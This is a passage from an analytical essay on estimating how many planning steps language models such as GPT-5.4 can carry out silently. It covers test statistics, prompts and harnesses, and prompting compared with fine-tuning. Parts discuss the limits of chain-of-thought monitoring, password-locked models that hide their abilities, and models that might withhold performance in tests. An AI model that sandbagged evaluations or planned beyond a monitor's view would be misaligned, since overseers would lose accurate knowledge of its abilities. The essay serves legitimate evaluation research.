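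Fine-tuning matched or beat prompting in all four models, but four is a small sample. If the models were chosen at random from all language models, and prompting beat fine-tuning in 53% of that population, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no such exception among the four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore rules out only exception rates above about 53%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 29 models without an exception.

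The models are also not a random sample. Xu and colleagues used base versions of the three Qwen models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are finished products. The Qwen models also trained on far more examples than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o is therefore the only close parallel to GPT-5.4, and the empirical case arguably rests on that single model.

The detailed scores are stronger evidence than the count. Across the four models, the prompted model passed the statistical test on about thirty combinations of depth and branch number. The fine-tuned model scored higher on every one, usually by a wide margin. These results are not independent, since they come from only four models, but they cover puzzles of different sizes, with a separate training run for each. Training sometimes failed at greater depths, but never on a puzzle that the same model could already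 solve better than chance with three examples.

GPT-4o came closest to an exception on five-step puzzles with four branches, where it got 30 of 100 right with examples in its prompt and 21 of 100 after training. This isn't a real reversal, because neither score is distinguishable from the 25 expected from guessing. But a real one could occur if a prompted model had a little skill and the training run failed.

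GPT-5.4's few-shot LPC was two steps above its zero-shot LPC. For the other four models, the gain was at most one step, and three of them had no gain. No trained model in the study had to make up for losing as much help from its examples as GPT-5.4 would, so the four models are weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 at seven steps than at five or six.

The ordering premise is still more likely true than not. GPT-5.4 can evidently carry out the calculation at seven steps, and training usually strengthens an ability a model already has. Six steps would be a safer lower bound, because GPT-5.4 did well at that depth with examples and came within one answer of passing without them.

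A model that learned to solve seven-step puzzles through fine-tuning would meet the definition of "discovery", but the word might not fit, because the model might be using a method it had learned from easier puzzles or written solutions before the experiment began.

### The stronger claim that prompting tracks training

Xu and colleagues can draw conclusions about how far GPT-5.4 falls short of deep planning only if few-shot performance is close to fine-tuned performance. Their introduction states this premise, saying that few-shot results "closely track" the fine-tuned ceilings. They infer from it that the limit on planning is "unlikely to vanish abruptly" in the most capable current models.

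In its list of findings, the paper stops distinguishing prompted results from trained ones. The list puts the discovery ceiling at seven steps, just below the generalization ceiling of eight. Seven is GPT-5.4's prompted score, and no model that the researchers trained got past five.

Either the ordering premise or the tracking premise can be true without the other. If fine-tuning added twenty steps to every model, the ordering premise would hold but the tracking premise would be false. If it instead moved each model up or down one step at random, tracking would still hold, but the models that moved down would violate the ordering premise. Evidence that training never does worse than prompting is therefore not evidence that it does only slightly better.

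There is still a good case that few-shot performance tracks fine-tuned performance. The gap between the two was zero steps in one model and one step in the other three. It stayed this small even though the models came from two companies, one was four times the size of another, and the training sets ranged from 100 to 10,000 examples. If few-shot and fine-tuned performance were only weakly related, at least one gap would probably have been larger.

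There is also a reason to expect a small gap. If each additional step multiplies the search training must do, as Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument suggests, a fixed amount of training could add a step or two to what a model can do, but not twenty. GPT-5.4's results fit this account, because the examples helped it by two steps and then stopped helping. Xu and colleagues also cite other researchers' findings that models struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to star graphs.

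Their conclusion is also modest. A limit that rises from seven steps to eight or nine has not vanished abruptly. If the gap of zero or one step held for GPT-5.4, its limit after training would be seven or eight.

The weakness is that the four models' few-shot LPCs were all three or four. With so little variation, it's hard to tell whether few-shot performance tracks fine-tuned performance or the models just have similar limits. Guessing "four or five" for every fine-tuned model, without looking at the few-shot results, would have been right each time. Qwen 2.5-32B, Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o had the same few-shot LPC, but after training one reached four steps and the others five.

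GPT-5.4's seven steps are well outside that range, and the results from the four models don't determine how to extend the pattern. Training added at most one step to any of the four, and if the same limit holds for GPT-5.4, its ceiling is seven or eight. The largest proportional gain was a third, when Qwen 3-8B went from three steps to four, and if that proportion is the limit instead, GPT-5.4 could reach about nine. Both rules fit the data, and so would rules that allow much larger gains.

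Tracking also depends on the threshold for success. The LPC counts any skill that is clearly above chance, so a model can have an LPC of four and still get most four-step puzzles wrong. If the threshold were a skill of 0.9 on at least one version of the puzzle, GPT-4o would reach three steps with prompting and five with training. None of the three Qwen models would reach even three steps with prompting, where their best score was 0.59, but all would reach four or five with training. On this stricter measure, prompting badly understates what training can do, but the ordering premise holds as well as before.

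The stricter measure is the relevant one when reliability matters. Prompted GPT-5.4 is highly reliable up to four steps, and at five steps it passes the 0.9 threshold on one version. Its LPC of seven gives little idea of the depth it could reach reliably after training.

The researchers' interpretation of scale has a related problem. They stress that GPT-5.4, though far more capable overall, went only one step deeper than GPT-4o in the zero-shot test. But in the few-shot test, which they use as a proxy for training, GPT-4o reached four steps and GPT-5.4 reached seven. This three-step gain is larger than the two-step gap between the trained GPT-4o and a network with 1.6 million weights. If few-shot results do track trained ceilings, the ceiling rose quickly between August 2024 and March 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to separate the effect of size from that of different training data,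 but the trend is hardly evidence of a stable limit.

Results from smaller models also suggest that silent planning improves with size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on simple language tasks, such as choosing the right article before a planned noun, and found that larger models planned more. These tasks are too different from star graphs to estimate how many steps a model can plan, but the results don't suggest that scale has stopped helping.

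### Why the reassurance about monitoring needs tracking

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on models having to write down their harder plans. Xu and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) suggesting that when a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning tends to be faithful to how the model solves the task.

In their appendix on monitoring, Xu and colleagues write that their work "confirms" that models need to write out their reasoning for complex tasks, and that this gives monitoring a safety margin. For the open models and GPT-4o, they can cite training runs that failed. They have no training runs for GPT-5.4, so for that model the claim depends on the seven it reached when prompted being close to the most it could learn.

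If tracking holds and GPT-5.4 could learn to plan at most eight or nine steps silently, the model would have to write down part of any longer plan, and a monitor could catch it. The lower bound alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it doesn't limit how many more steps the model could learn to plan silently.

A rising lower bound weakens this kind of reassurance. Each time an evaluator finds a better prompt and the bound rises, the range of plans known to escape the monitor grows. The bound could well rise further, even for an unchanged GPT-5.4. Redwood Research found that repeating a question in the prompt improved models' answers when they could not write out their reasoning, and Xu and colleagues gave each puzzle only once.

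Tracking would not be enough by itself either, because developers can use other kinds of training that may take a model well past its discovery ceiling. Xu and colleagues allow for this in their abstract, which says that deep strategies "may need to be explicitly taught or externalized", but a monitor can see only the strategies that are externalized.

Changes in how developers build models could weaken the connection further. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the longest chain of calculation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. The idea comes from a 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In today's usual design, the model must turn its work into text at each new token before it continues. A design that carried internal states forward instead could allow much longer calculations without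 readable text, and results from GPT-5.4 would then be a poor guide. Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow, which would give outsiders evidence about this limit that they cannot get from prompting.

The prompting results have already reduced the margin for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who ran only the zero-shot test would have concluded that the model could do five silent steps, but adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the number to seven.

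## Prompts, sample sizes and statistical error

GPT-5.4 has a latent planning capacity (LPC) of five steps without examples and seven with them. Both numbers depend on how Xu and colleagues decided whether a score was better than guessing. Their rule was very strict and they used few puzzles, so a model with a real but modest skill could still fail.

### The test behind "above chance"

Suppose a model gets 15 of 100 ten-branch puzzles right. Guessing would give about 10, so the model may have some skill or may just have been lucky. A binomial test calculates the probability that a guesser with a one-in-ten chance on each puzzle would get 15 or more right, which is about 7%. The test is one-sided, meaning it checks only for unusually high scores.

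Xu and colleagues count a score as a pass only if this probability is at most 1 in 100,000. On 100 ten-branch puzzles, a pass takes 26 correct answers. The strict threshold compensates for the model needing to pass only one of the five versions at each depth. With the 5% threshold that many researchers accept, a model that guessed on all five versions would pass a given depth up to 23% of the time.

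The GPT models answered 100 puzzles of each kind and the Qwen models 2,048. The table applies the same rule to both test sizes.

| Branches | Expected from guessing, out of 100 | Needed to pass, out of 100 | Skill needed with 100 puzzles | Skill needed with 2,048 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 72 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 33 | 55 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 25 | 46 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 20 | 39 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
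| 10 | 10 | 26 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Luck averages out over a long test, so a smaller skill is detectable. The GPT models needed about five times as much skill as the Qwen models to pass.

This made no difference to the trained models, which scored close to either 1 or 0, but it matters for the prompted ones. Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-32B both passed at four steps with examples in the prompt, but neither had a skill above 0.20 on any version. With the same skill on a 100-puzzle test, both would have failed, and their few-shot LPC would have been three instead of four.

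This difference in test sensitivity weakens the evidence that few-shot performance tracks fine-tuned performance. The gap between the two was zero or one step in all four models, but only because the Qwen models were measured with the more sensitive test. If all four had been measured with the GPT models' test and had scored the same, the gap would have been one step in three models and two steps in Qwen 3-32B. GPT-5.4's seven steps come from the less sensitive test, so the comparison suggests a trained ceiling of eight or nine steps rather than seven or eight.

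Testing on more puzzles might also have raised the GPT models' results. GPT-4o had a few-shot skill of 0.24 on five-step puzzles with two branches. That could be luck with only 100 puzzles, but the same skill over 2,048 puzzles would pass easily.

### GPT-5.4 at six steps, recalculated

Without examples, GPT-5.4 failed at six steps. The following recalculation converts the skills that Xu and colleagues published back into numbers of correct answers.

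| Branches | Skill | Correct, out of 100 | Expected from guessing | Short of a pass by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 55 | 50 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 47 | 33.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 42 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 38 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| All | | 207 | 138.3 | |

The ten-branch score narrowly missed the threshold. A guesser would get 25 or more right about once in 76,000 tests, but to pass, a score had to be one that guessing would reach at most once in 100,000.

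GPT-5.4 beat guessing on every version, which is overlooked if these results are treated as five separate failures but counts when they are added together. The model got 207 of 500 puzzles right, 68.7 more than a guesser would expect. Whether luck could explain this depends on the standard deviation, which measures how much a guesser's total typically varies. The variance for each version is 100 × 1/k × (1 − 1/k), which gives 25, 22.2, 18.75, 16 and 9. These add up to about 91, so the standard deviation is about 9.5. GPT-5.4 was therefore about 7.2 standard deviations above guessing, and a guesser would score that high less than once in a billion tests.

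The pooled test looks for skill across all five versions together, whereas Xu and colleagues looked for a clear skill on at least one. A test chosen after the scores are known is also somewhat suspect, because an analyst could try several and keep the most favourable. But allowing for a few dozen alternative tests would barely weaken a result this strong. GPT-5.4 could plan six steps without any examples, though not reliably.

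At seven steps, the same calculation gives 167 correct answers, about three standard deviations above guessing. A guesser would do that well about once in 600 tests. This is suggestive, but it falls well short of the original standard, and the suspicion about tests chosen afterwards matters more here. At eight steps, there are 134 correct answers, slightly fewer than expected from guessing.

The three examples therefore added less depth than the rise from five to seven steps implies. They made the model much more reliable on six-step puzzles, but it already had some ability to solve them without examples. The recalculation also widens GPT-5.4's zero-shot lead over GPT-4o from one step to at least two, because GPT-4o's total on five-step puzzles was still no better than guessing.

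### What the test would miss at eight steps

GPT-5.4's few-shot failure at eight steps is open to the same doubt. How informative the failure is depends on the test's power, the probability that a model with a given skill will pass.

The next table shows the power of the 100-puzzle test for a model with the same true skill on all five versions. The last column gives the power of a pooled test on the same 500 puzzles, with the same one-in-100,000 limit on false passes.

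| True skill at eight steps | Chance of passing the published test | Chance of passing a pooled test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 40% | 87% |
| 0.20 | 83% | over 99% |

The published test is more likely than not to miss any skill below about 0.16. A model with a skill of 0.15 would get about 23 or 24 of 100 ten-branch puzzles right, more than twice as many as a guesser, but would still fail the test most of the time. GPT-5.4's failure is therefore good evidence that it had no strong ability at eight steps with that prompt, but not good evidence that it had no ability at all. Its few-shot skill had been falling gradually since five steps, so it could easily have had a little left at eight.

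More puzzles would help, and an evaluator needs more of them when each has fewer branches. Detecting a skill of 0.10 nine times out of ten takes about 450 puzzles with ten branches but about 3,100 with two. A guesser gets half of the two-branch puzzles right, so a small skill is hard to distinguish from luck.

With enough puzzles, any skill above zero passes the test. On the 2,048-puzzle test, a model that got 13% of ten-branch puzzles right, instead of the 10% expected by chance, would count as able to plan at that depth. A model's LPC can therefore go up just because the evaluator used more puzzles. Two models' LPCs are comparable only if both models took tests of the same size, or if the evaluator also sets a minimum skill.

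### Getting a higher score through the interface

It makes sense for an evaluator to try many prompts, because a failed one wastes only time and money and doesn't weaken a lower bound established with an earlier prompt. Xu and colleagues used a single few-shot prompt with three examples. They had changed the wording once, because in early trials the prompt they used for fine-tuned models often led models that had not been fine-tuned to add explanations.

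The obvious thing to try is giving GPT-5.4 more examples. GPT-4o trained on 100 solved puzzles, so putting 100 in GPT-5.4's prompt would make the comparison fairer. For seven-step puzzles with four branches, that would take roughly 15,000 tokens. It would also be easy to reword the instructions or to repeat each puzzle, as Redwood Research did with its questions.

An evaluator could also mix easy and hard examples in the prompt. Saparov and colleagues' small networks learned deep searches from a mixture of depths, and a prompt that starts with three-step puzzles might help for the same reason, though learning from a prompt may work differently. The evaluator could also describe the method. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their steps, they told the models to work backwards from the target. They did not give GPT-5.4 this hint, but an evaluator could, while still asking for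 only the answer.

These last two changes affect what the result bounds. A hint about the method, or a set of easier examples, gives the model help that it would not get from training on one depth with only final answers. If GPT-5.4 solved nine-step puzzles after reading the hint, that would show it can carry out nine steps silently once it is told the method, but not that it could have discovered the method from nine-step puzzles.

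Evaluators can't allow tools or longer runs on star graphs, because a model that can run a short program or write notes no longer needs to plan silently. On tasks where only the outcome matters, tools and longer runs can affect results more than anything in the prompt.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with humans. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can see.

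In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two sets of scores for OpenAI's newest model on the same games, each with a different harness. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the history when it gets too long.

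| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Nobody trained the model between the two tests, so 62.7% was a valid lower bound but a very poor estimate of the model's limit. Maximum reasoning effort didn't close the gap. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

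OpenAI had already described the cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that the official harness deleted the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out each game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history instead of cutting it raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that test itself, on games that anyone can study in advance, and had an interest in the result. ARC Prize later found a larger effect when it tested the newer model on games it does not fully publish.

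The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, because all of them work under the same conditions. Finding out what a model can do requires the harness that gets the most out of it. Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to errors. TNW admits it made this mistake when it compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

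A harness can also contain part of the solution. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them along with the cost. The same rule would serve evaluators seeking a lower bound, because if a person has written the difficult part into the harness, the result partly measures that person's ability.

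Tools raise a similar issue even when the model builds them itself. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could run code. For one maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find a route, fight and predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A safety assessment often needs to measure that combined performance, because someone misusing the model could give it the same tools.

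### Why the best of many prompts looks too good

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can overstate a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 wordings on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is only guessing whatever the wording. Each score will be about 50%, give or take five points, but the best of the 20 will average about 59%, with the extra nine points due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is also a selected score, the best of six reasoning settings. Selection probably inflated it only slightly, because all six scores with that harness lie within 3.2 points of each other. Selection can't explain the 36-point gap between the harnesses at maximum effort.

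The remedy is to try all the prompts on one set of questions, then test the highest-scoring prompt once on a second set that played no part in the choice. In the example of the 20 wordings, the winner's score would fall back to about 50%. The evaluator may not have picked the best prompt, but the second score is still a fair measure of the one they picked, which is enough for a lower bound. A second set is easy to make for star graphs because a program can generate as many new puzzles as needed.

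Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, explain that held-out tests are dependable as long as the test questions are independent random draws from the same source. The tests require no assumptions about how the model works inside, so they suit closed models. The evaluator has to keep the held-out questions out of the prompt search. If the result is disappointing and the evaluator adjusts the prompt and runs the same questions again, those questions have become part of the set used to choose the prompt.

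A strict pass mark also helps prevent false passes when evaluators try many prompts. Twenty prompts on five versions of a puzzle make 100 tests at each depth. If each test had a 5% chance of a false pass, a model that was only guessing would be almost certain to pass at least one. With Xu and colleagues' limit of one in 100,000, that chance is at most one in 1,000, and it would still be at most 5% after a thousand prompts. This strict limit makes their test poor at detecting weak skills but well suited to a long search for better prompts. However, the winning prompt's skill score will still be too high until the evaluator measures it on new puzzles.

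A held-out test also measures performance only on the kinds of question it contains. Wu and colleagues prove that when the kinds have nothing in common, measuring a model's performance on each can take a separate sample, so ten kinds can take about ten times as many questions as one. Star graphs with different numbers of branches are an example, since no puzzle belongs to two versions. Testing GPT-5.4 on 500 puzzles, 100 from each of five versions, gives a good estimate of its average skill, but the estimate for any one version is no better than 100 puzzles can provide. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many questions.

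Their theory applies to a model that stays fixed during the evaluation. An evaluator can use it to estimate how well GPT-5.4 performs with a given prompt, but even a very large sample of that performance doesn't measure what the model would do after training.

### Many attempts as a substitute for training

A popular way to get closer to answering that question without training the model is to let it try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any of its answers is right. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Here, n is the number of attempts, because k already stands for the number of branches in a star graph.

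Reinforcement learning builds on a model's successful attempts, so it only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a maths problem once in 100 attempts, training has a success to reinforce. The model's score with 100 attempts might therefore indicate how well it would do with one attempt after training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this idea on several families of models, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse with a large number of attempts. The base models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that this form of training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, without giving it new abilities.

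A trained model can fall behind its base model when both are given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 10% of its attempts. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second. With a single attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 10% to 45%. With 50 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only one.

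If this result held everywhere, a base model's score over very many attempts would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title replies directly to the earlier paper, disputes this. It claims that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems. There is good reason to think this possible, because later attempts come from a model that training has already changed. A problem the model could not solve at first may become solvable once it has mastered easier ones. Longer training could have the same effect without a planned order, because each improvement changes what the model tries next.

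The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers will almost certainly see no successes. A developer whose training run makes ten million attempts at the problem would see about ten successes and could reinforce them. So even if reinforcement learning only strengthened behavior the model could already produce, an outsider's sample would be too small to show the limit of what training could achieve.

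The earlier paper also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning. Repeated sampling is therefore weak evidence of what a model could learn from a better teacher. Outsiders can also usually test a closed model only after the developer's own reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed the range of problems the model can solve, many attempts with the finished model will understate what the base model could do.

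On star graphs, the measure fails for the simpler reason that random guessing scores well. A model that picks one of two branches at random is right half the time. With n attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, or 75% for two attempts, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten. This is true at any depth, so a model with no ability to plan would appear to solve puzzles a thousand steps deep. With ten branches, guessing takes more attempts, but 50 random attempts will still include the right answer 99.5% of the time. The measure can even rank models in the wrong order. A model that repeats its answer on every attempt at a puzzle and is right on 62% of two-branch puzzles still scores 62% after ten attempts, while random guessing scores 99.9%.

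The same thing happens on any task with few possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses will include the correct one 63% of the time. Repeated attempts are informative when a lucky guess is very unlikely, as with a working program or a full proof.

An evaluator can still use repeated attempts on star graphs by having the model answer each puzzle 25 times and scoring only its most common answer. Voting doesn't help a model that guesses, so the chance level on two-branch puzzles stays at one in two. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each attempt at every such puzzle would rise to about 85%, which makes a weak skill much easier to detect. Voting would not raise the score of a model that always gets the same 60% of puzzles right and the same 40% wrong.

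## How prompting and fine-tuning compare on other tasks

Xu and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on one kind of puzzle and four models. Other researchers have compared them on invented facts, made-up grammars, programming problems and exam questions, and found exceptions to both premises. In some experiments, fine-tuning on material did worse than putting it in the prompt, which contradicts the ordering premise. In others, a model did very badly with examples in its prompt but very well after training, which contradicts the tracking premise.

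### Facts a model has stored but cannot use

Suppose a model trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and someone then asks it who directed the film. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can answer such reversed questions, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and an existing collection of sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training. The test gave the model the description and checked which of four names it rated most likely.

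With the training sentences in its prompt, the model was right almost every time. With neither the sentences nor fine-tuning, it did about as well as random guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning on the sentences made it worse than that, and it was almost never right. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose names it had seen in that position.

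Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap using 75 invented news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about their consequences. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. One question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Models with at least 3 billion weights scored well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on the news alone. The two smallest models did poorly even with the news in the prompt.

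This is likely because fine-tuning makes the words of the training text more probable and does little else. After enough passes through the addiplication item, a model can complete the sentence that defines the word. But it hasn't practiced applying the definition, and a question about 3 and 4 looks quite different from the training sentence. When the definition is in the prompt, the model can use skills it already has to substitute the two numbers.

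If this explanation is right, practice in using the facts should close the gap, and it largely does. Park and colleagues had each model write questions about the news and answer them with the news in its prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on these questions and answers without the news. This brought the larger models close to the scores they got in mathematics and coding with the news in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the training data, then added these to the training set. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat having the original data in the prompt. Everything the models wrote followed from facts already in the training data, so the first fine-tuned models lacked a way to use those facts.

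The order of the training text also mattered. When Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each training conversation, before the question and answer, the models learned almost nothing. They attribute this to the news making the answer easy to predict, which leaves little error for training to correct. A fine-tuning run can therefore fail because the training file is badly arranged.

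These failures apply only partly to star graphs. A star-graph puzzle contains all the facts the model needs, and the model has to learn a procedure for using them. In the closest experiment, which Lampinen and colleagues describe as exploratory, they invented a procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, in which 35ˣ becomes x³⁵ and "sin" becomes "meep", with further rules for combining the parts. They gave both methods the same number of worked examples and tested them on combinations not in the examples. With few examples, prompting generally did better. As the number grew, the fine-tuned model improved steadily while the prompted model's score barely changed.

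Xu and colleagues used far more examples for training than for prompting (100 versus three for GPT-4o), which makes the ordering premise safer. If OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5.4 on only three seven-step puzzles, the model might well do worse than it does with three in its prompt, but training on 100 or 10,000 puzzles would have a much better chance of doing at least as well as prompting.

Model size is another reason for caution. On a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests where the larger version did better with prompting, such as drawing a conclusion from two premises. The smallest Qwen models also gained little from having the news in their prompts. Stronger models seem to make better use of prompts, which makes prompting harder for training to match. GPT-5.4 is stronger than the four models on which Xu and colleagues tested the ordering premise.

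### Learning a made-up grammar

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models from several families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on invented languages. Each language is a set of strings that obey a fixed grammar. In one, the symbols are the digits 1 to 9, some rules define which short runs of digits are allowed, and others determine how the runs may combine. The models saw 1 to 1,024 valid strings, either in the prompt or as training data, without instructions.

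The researchers then checked whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single mistake. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Model family | Average score with up to 32 examples in the prompt | Average fine-tuned score, over training sets of 1 to 1,024 examples |
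|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Opt | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The two columns use different numbers of examples, so the difference between them overstates the advantage of fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also did better for most models when both methods had the same examples, and its lead grew as the number of examples increased. Prompting came close for a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These results support the ordering premise.

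The comparisons on other tasks do not support the tracking premise. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Their prompted scores ranged from little better than guessing to fairly good, and gave no indication that the models would score almost the same after fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B scored below 0.6 with prompting, while the older and slightly smaller Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.75. An evaluator who used these scores to estimate what the models could learn would have ranked the two wrongly and underestimated both.

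The prompted scores were still informative, because the families rank in nearly the same order in both columns. All the models eventually reached the same level, so the small differences in the second column must come mostly from the smaller training sets. Few-shot performance may therefore indicate how quickly a model will learn a task, even when it is a poor guide to the level the model can reach.

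Prompted scores also depended on which symbols the language used. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that models rarely see in pretraining, Qwen-2.5-7B did much worse with prompting but about as well as before with fine-tuning. Similarly, Gemini's prompted score fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. Xu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the nodes, so unfamiliar symbols probably did not hurt GPT-5.4's performance. An evaluator could check this by running the same puzzles with letters or common words as labels.

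Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the test differed from the training data. Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the new languages without further training. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. Discovery-ceiling tests use new puzzles of the same shape as the training puzzles, which is the situation where fine-tuning did best. This similarity is a better reason to accept the ordering premise for star graphs than the fact that the premise held for all four models.

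Earlier comparisons of the two methods conflicted. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this partly to unequal numbers of examples, which favoured fine-tuning in some studies, and partly to weak training, which favoured prompting in others. One study made only one pass through its training data, while Ghosh and colleagues made 50 and used the best result. The ordering premise is therefore plausible only when the fine-tuning is done well, and an outsider who relies on a developer's automatic settings has limited control over its quality. Ghosh and colleagues' results also come from models with at most 13 billion weights that had not been trained to follow instructions, so GPT-5.4 is well outside the range they tested.

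### Abilities that examples in the prompt do not bring out

A model can have everything it needs for a task and still fail when prompted with a few examples. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, produced this failure in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on invented facts about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute. A long run of filler tokens separated the subject from the attribute, and the pattern of these tokens indicated which kind of attribute would follow. It was as if every text about a landmark used one style of sentence to give its country and another to give the year it was built.

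The network learned the facts and could recall them after the usual filler. But its accuracy was close to zero when the researchers removed the filler and gave it pairs of subjects and attributes, like those in the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which should continue with "Greece".

They next fine-tuned the network on prompts of this kind about half of the subjects, and it then answered well about the other half too. The fine-tuning had not covered the facts about those other subjects, so the network must have kept them from its earlier training and learned a new way to retrieve them. The experiment shows that a network can score near zero with few-shot prompting and still have a great deal of relevant knowledge. It does not show that large language models have this particular weakness, since they can already handle the landmark prompt.

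In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues deliberately created a similar gap in models with about 7 billion weights. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the model without the password.

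On programming, mathematics and explaining errors in code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, doing so took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long written solution gives a model more to learn from than the letter of a correct option, and is harder to memorize. The answer to a star-graph puzzle is also very short, so if GPT-4o had a hidden ability to solve six-step puzzles, 100 examples might have been too few to bring it out.

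The locked MMLU model also shows that a prompted score can be far below what a model can do. It had learned to give the weak model's answers even though its prompts contained a correctly solved question. An evaluator could have truthfully reported its score as a lower bound, but fine-tuning on a few hundred questions would have shown that the model could do much better.

These experiments show that the tracking premise can fail, but not how often it does, because the researchers created the gap themselves. The researchers also warn that the locked abilities may be unusually easy to recover, since the models were trained specifically to perform well when given the password. In a small-scale version of the experiment, networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards. A model might also withhold performance during a test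 on its own. Its few-shot score would then still be a valid lower bound, but could be far below what it can do.

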